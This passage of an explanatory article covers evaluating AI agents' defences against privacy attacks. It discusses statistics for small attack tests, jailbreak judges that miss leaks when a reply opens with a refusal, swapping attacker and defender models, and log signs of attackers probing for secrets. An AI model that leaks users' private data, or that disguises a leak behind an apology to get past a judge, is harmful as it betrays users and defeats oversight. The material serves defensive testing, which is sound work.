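| Two users, all the data | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| One user | 1 of 12 (8.3%) | 0 of 12 |
| Two users, a quarter of the data | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |

The paper gives only the percentages. Its text describes 8.3 per cent as 2 of 24 attacks, but the separate columns are consistent with 1 of 12.

No successes in 12 attempts sounds reassuring. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

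*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 12 attempted attacks succeeds, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 22.1 per cent. Firewalls that let through 22 per cent of attacks would still block all 12 about one time in 20. If one attack succeeds, the limit rises to about 34 per cent.

The test therefore can't show whether rules from all the data are better than rules from a quarter of it. It does show that the firewalls helped against the privacy attacks, even when their rules came from less data. Ten of 12 attacks succeeded without the firewalls, which implies a true success rate of at least 56 per cent. The one success with the firewalls implies a rate of at most 34 per cent.

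Testers need 299 attempts without a success to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attack's success rate is below 1 per cent, or 473 attempts if one succeeds. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 attempts without a success. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, which is 1 per cent for 300 attempts.

These attempts have to differ from each other, because sending one message 300 times measures only how the agent responds to that message. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, and an adaptive attacker will look for ones that don't. The shop could test the agent on several hundred varied complaints to estimate everyday losses, and search separately for the most damage a determined customer could do. It should report the two results separately, because an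 average would measure neither everyday losses nor the worst case.

### Mistakes by the judge

When code can't tell whether an attack succeeded, testers usually have a model judge the transcript. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such judges' verdicts with human ones on 596 replies to harmful requests. When three general-purpose models labelled an attack successful, they were right 81 to 94 per cent of the time, but they caught only 6 to 65 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded. The model that caught the fewest would have made a defence that constantly failed look almost perfect.

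The judges were also easy to fool. Adding a sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed 39 to 88 per cent of their correct verdicts. An agent that apologises but then reveals the secret might get past such a judge. Gao used small open models and didn't refine their instructions, so a stronger judge would probably do better.

Asking the judge a narrow question also helps. Zhang and Yang asked theirs only whether an action contained any of the listed private facts, and its answers matched people's on 98.5 per cent of 200 actions. But a judge that looks for stated facts can miss those that an action only hints at.

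A judge's false alarms can make attacks look more successful than they are. Testers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of many attempts, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can estimate the real number of successes:

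real successes ≈ flagged attacks × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged attacks that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge catches. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 300 attacks as successful, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5. The estimate is then 10 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 18 successes, or 6 per cent of attacks instead of 3.3 per cent. Precision falls when successes are rare, so figures from another test can't be reused. Staff should read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

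### One model in every role, and familiar attacks

Because one model played every role in the firewall tests, a low attack success rate could mean that the defender was strong or that the attacker was weak. Changing the model in one role at a time separates these explanations. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the attacker, the leak score from direct requests rose only from 31.2 to 33.0 per cent in their 100 test scenarios. When they replaced the defender instead, it fell to 16.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the opponent throughout, which makes their six targets easier to compare.

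GPT-5 also judged the firewall tests, including those in which it played the other roles. This matters less than it might, because the judge used fixed criteria and ConVerse reported similar results with other judges.

A test is also too easy if its attacks helped to shape the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues derived their data abstraction rules partly from a fifth of the privacy attacks and two fifths of the security attacks on two users, then tested the firewalls on the whole benchmark. The overlap seems to have made little difference, since privacy attacks succeeded almost as rarely against the two users whose data was not used to derive the rules. However, the attacks on those two users came from the same benchmark, and people who had never seen it might attack quite differently. The language converter's form is less exposed to this problem because it was derived only from honest conversations.

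A company should set some attacks aside before writing any rules and use them only for the final test. Once it changes a rule in response to one of those attacks, it needs to replace that attack with a new one.

### What to watch after release

Real counterparties will try things that no tester thought of, and some of these attempts can be found in the system's logs. None of the following signs proves an attack, and most could also have an innocent explanation.

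- **Rejected fields.** If one seller keeps sending a field that the form forbids, such as a request for the employer's name, it is probably fishing for information. If many unrelated sellers send the same one, the form may lack something that honest sellers need.
- **Repeated requests for one fact.** A seller that asks for the traveller's budget, then her usual spending, then the most she has ever paid may be looking for wording that works. It may also not have understood the first reply. Code can count requests by the fact they seek when they arrive as fields, but free text needs a model to match them.
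- **Unusually long exchanges.** These suggest a gradual approach to a secret, an agent stuck in a loop, or a customer with a complicated problem. Short exchanges aren't necessarily safe. When Zhang and Yang's attackers simply asked, the defender leaked something in its first action in 27.1 per cent of runs, and in its fourth or later in only 1.8 per cent.
- **Deals close to the limit.** If hotels keep settling at 148 or 149 euros when the traveller's limit is 150, they may have learned the limit or inferred it from her assistant's offers. Rooms may also simply cost that much. A booking service with many customers could lower the limit slightly in a random half of negotiations. If prices fell in that half among similar deals, the limit would be influencing the price, either through a leak or through the way the agent bargains.
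- **Complaints from honest users.** These suggest that a constraint is too strict, or that its messages don't explain what to do next. Dishonest customers complain too, and many honest ones leave without saying anything, so staff should also read a sample of blocked conversations that nobody complained about.

When staff confirm an attack, they can add it and a few variations to the test set. The company should also repeat the whole test when it changes the model, even if the constraints stay the same. With Zhang and Yang's identity-checking instructions, the leak score was zero for GPT-4.1, 7.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, and 16.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano, which a company might choose because it is cheaper.
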